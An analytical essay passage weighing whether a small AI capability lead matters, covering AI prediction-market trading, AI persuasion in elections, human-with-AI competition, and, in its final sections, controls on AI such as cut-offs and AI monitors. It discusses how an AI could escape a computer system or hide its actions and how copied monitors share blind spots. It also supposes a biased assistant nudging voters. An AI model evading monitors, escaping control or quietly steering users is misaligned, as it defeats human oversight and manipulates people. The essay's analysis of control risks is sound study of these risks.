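In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote, Narayanan compares two hypothetical AI agents that are both 70 per cent accurate. One always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, while the other fails unpredictably at any task 30 per cent of the time. A business can use the first agent for the tasks it does well, but can't rely on the second for anything important. His team found that models released over about two years became much more accurate, but that their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

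Shared mistakes can also harm the people an AI makes decisions about. According to an O'Reilly article, biased employers used to reject qualified applicants one at a time. If a thousand employers use the same program, all of them may reject an applicant it misjudges.

### Trading on forecasts

Trading is the most direct way to make money from slightly better forecasts. The founder of Preseen told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander believes him, but the only evidence in Astral Codex Ten is the founder's own account. Founders whose programs lost money also have less reason to talk about them.

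An AI wouldn't need to be an extraordinary forecaster to turn $35 into $2 million. Suppose it bets at even odds, wins 60 per cent of the time and stakes a fifth of its money on each bet. Its money would typically grow by about 2 per cent per bet, so it would reach $2 million after about 540 bets, or 18 bets a week for 30 weeks.

By the end, though, it would be staking $400,000 on a single question, and Alexander says that traders can usually put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. If the limit is $5,000, the AI makes an average of $1,000 per bet and needs about 2,000 bets, or 66 a week, to make $2 million. A person who took six hours to find and study each market could place about seven bets in a working week. With the same accuracy and stakes, that person would make about $200,000 in seven months, so the rest of the AI's profit would come from speed.

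The strategy is also dangerous if mistakes coincide. In a bad year, when only 45 per cent of bets win, a trader who stakes a fifth of their remaining money each time would typically lose 98 per cent of their starting money over 100 bets.

Rivals reduce the profit further. Every dollar that one trader wins on a prediction market comes from another trader. The founder told Alexander that the AI could not repeat its success over the next seven months, because it had already taken the easy money and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

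FutureSearch, which claims to have beaten the stock market by 25 per cent, is also cautious about its evidence. The company's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that its profits on prediction markets fluctuate wildly because it has made only hundreds of trades. He also says that most AIs making money on the prediction market Polymarket don't predict any better than other traders. Some profit from the gap between buying and selling prices, some from price differences between markets, and some from trading on news before others do.

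Schwarz describes a hedge fund that tried to judge, within 300 seconds of a news report, whether the event would make the price of Bitcoin more volatile. An AI might do this no more accurately than a careful analyst and still make all the money, because it could trade before the analyst had finished reading. The start-ups' profits, even if real, are therefore poor evidence of how accurately AI forecasts. They also may not last, because a faster AI could take them.

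### Persuading millions of people in a close election

Suppose a campaign uses AI to text 5 million voters in one state shortly before an election. If 1.7 per cent reply, as in the American campaign described earlier, the AI has 85,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, these would take human volunteers about 20,000 hours, or a week of full-time work for 500 people. A large campaign could manage that, but the AI could do it in an evening for much less money.

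The number of votes gained would still be small. Kalla and Broockman estimate that contact late in a campaign persuades one voter in 800. At that rate, human volunteers would gain 106 votes. An AI twice as persuasive would gain 212, which would change the margin by about 425 if all of them had previously supported the opponent. For comparison, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

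A small lead in persuasion could decide an extremely close election, but elections that close are rare, and the other party can use AI too. If both campaigns use equally persuasive programs to text the same voters, the effects should roughly cancel out.

A company whose AI assistant many people already use could have much more influence. If 20 million voters consult the same assistant and a slight bias in its answers changes one vote in a thousand, that would be 20,000 votes. Here it helps the company that all copies of the assistant behave alike, because they push every user in the same direction.

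*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* noted in September 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. This is good evidence against very large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because nobody could detect a change of a few hundred votes from an election result.

### People with AI against AI alone

If people can use AI too, AI's lead over unaided people may be a poor guide to who would win a real competition. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman similarly compare two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. The second company's only advantage is whatever it gains by replacing the human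 chief executive with AI.

A lead in programming or chemistry matters much less in this comparison, because both companies have it. But the comparison assumes people can get tools nearly as good as the AI they are competing with, and can trust those tools. Barak and Edelman think people may be able to extract useful components from powerful AI systems without giving them long-term goals. They also argue that people could check an AI's work even if they couldn't have produced it themselves.

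The strongest reply is that a person working with an AI may add nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has happened in chess, and *ai is not normal technology* predicts the same in other fields. A chief executive helps the company by correcting the AI's worst mistakes but harms it by overruling the AI when it is right, and waiting for a human decision always takes time.

Narayanan himself may expect people to make few of the decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, discusses an interview in which Narayanan, as the post's author understands him, predicts that chief executives will leave most or all of their companies' big decisions to AI.

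A person can be in charge without improving the decisions. Someone who plays every move a chess engine suggests can still stop playing, and a chief executive who follows an AI's advice on every contract can still decide to sell the company. People with AI might therefore perform no better than AI alone and still be much safer. That is a reason to keep people in charge, but it doesn't show that a company that does so will beat its competitors.

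### Does intelligence help less with long-range plans?

Barak and Edelman expect AI's lead to be largest in work that people can judge soon after it is finished, such as software or a bridge design. They expect a much smaller lead in setting strategy for a company or a country, because a strategy can take years to succeed or fail and many unpredictable people affect the result. As in weather forecasting, sophisticated methods beat simple rules of thumb by a wide margin in the short term, but their advantage shrinks when they are used to predict further ahead.

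Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average on cognitive ability. Doctors had scored higher, at 1.2, but earned a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1 per cent.

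The same data can support the opposite conclusion. Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees had scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so the people running larger companies were also better at the tests. Their high pay suggests that even slightly better decisions are worth a lot to a large company. We can also learn little about a machine that can read every contract a company has signed from differences between Swedish executives.

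Long-range planning is also harder to learn. Suppose that each decision has a 1 per cent chance of ruining a project. A project with 100 decisions then avoids ruin 37 per cent of the time, but one with 1,000 decisions does so only about once in 23,000 attempts. An AI that learned only from successful projects would have almost no examples of long ones. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't go back to last year and launch a different product.

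Yet good strategists don't need to foresee the whole future, because they can change their plans. Chess engines rarely see the end of the game either, but their small advantages add up. An AI that made slightly better decisions every week could be far ahead after ten years without a ten-year plan. Barak and Edelman could answer that a human executive with a good AI adviser would make nearly the same weekly decisions. Their case therefore depends more on people having access to good AI than on the world being unpredictable.

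### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should be about power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have roughly the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but technology makes them far more powerful. An AI could likewise be very capable but have little power if people didn't give it money, equipment or authority.

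Chess gives some support to this view. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates from Elo ratings that an ordinary grandmaster would easily beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen. People have a comparable advantage over AI in the real world, because they own the factories and run the courts. But the chess engine Leela has since beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a rook, so a material advantage protects the weaker side only up to a point. A commenter on the essay adds that the lesson changes as the range of possible strategies grows, from noughts and crosses to chess to Go.

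*ai is not normal technology* replies that intelligence is necessary for power, though not sufficient. The most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but they can hire clever people such as physicists. An AI with money could also hire people and other AIs. It could earn that money by trading or writing software, so a small lead in ordinary work might become a source of power over time. However, it would be competing with people using similar systems to earn money for themselves.

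### When one field is enough

Averages across many tasks matter less if one task decides everything else. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so they would have to show that no such strategy exists. The objection overstates what Barak and Edelman have to prove, since they claim only that their conclusion is more likely than not, but it is a good reason not to rely on averages.

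Contests with a single winner can turn a small lead into a large prize. If two companies are racing to patent the same drug, the first to file may get the whole market, even if it files only a day earlier. But a slightly better company that wins 60 per cent of such races still has a 40 per cent chance of losing any one of them, including the most important.

Computer security favours an attacker with many attempts, because the defender has to stop them all. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of getting in. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defender who notices the first failed attempts can fix the weakness. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to help people prove mathematically that much more of their software is secure. The result may depend on whether defenders or attackers get the best systems first.

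AI research is another field that could matter more than all the others. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use their systems to build better ones, which then do the research even faster. If that happens, AI's small lead over humans will soon become a large one.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says we should take AI self-improvement seriously, but he doesn't think it leads automatically to superintelligence. AI might greatly improve qualities it can test, such as speed and efficiency. He thinks creativity is harder to improve because nobody has a clear test for it. Even a system that could improve itself would still have to wait 10 to 15 years for the clinical trials of a new medicine.

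### What to expect, and how soon

These disagreements lead to very different forecasts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that AI's effects will be slow and gradual even if its abilities keep growing quickly. Narayanan compares AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing their steam engines with electric generators, and they took 40 years to learn that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory. He expects knowledge workers to become more like crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. He says this framework holds only until something such as self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from those of earlier technologies.

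Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at much technical work, including hacking and parts of scientific research, but they doubt that it will take over leadership. They think a country could have millions of AI engineers and still have a human government that makes only somewhat better decisions than before.

The AI Futures Project thinks it hardly matters how fast most organisations adopt AI. It expects the boldest users to set the pace, and says AI could transform the world even if only AI companies, the government and the armed forces adopted it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples are less relevant to these groups, because AI companies already use their own latest models and the two explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. But the Project also expects a superintelligent AI to help remove other obstacles by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy, and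 the limits of that kind of persuasion are in dispute.

### Could people keep control?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people could lose control of AI. More capable systems gain more power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly concentrate on the second step. They try to *align* AI, which means making sure it doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on the first step, and try to stop AI from gaining dangerous power. They recommend giving each system access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs for when it crosses a safety threshold.

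They don't want a person to approve every action. If 10,000 agents each took one action a minute and each check took a minute, checking every action would require 10,000 reviewers. In practice, the reviewers would start approving everything, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to the human level, because they give people time to find something better. It doubts they would stop a much more capable system, and compares relying on them to using a secure web connection as protection against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. It would rather ensure that AI doesn't want to attack us.

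If AI's lead stays small, controls like these are more likely to work, because people with AI tools can understand most of what a system is doing. But safety depends on the system's ability at a few tasks, such as breaking into computers, hiding what it is doing and persuading its overseers, rather than on its average lead across all tasks. An AI that wrote novels no better than ours could still escape from a computer system if it was much better than its overseers at finding flaws in software.

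Using AI to monitor other AI also works less well when the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose three monitoring programs each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given dangerous action one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all three will miss it one time in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones. A simpler monitor may have different blind spots, but it may also be less able to interpret the actions it monitors.
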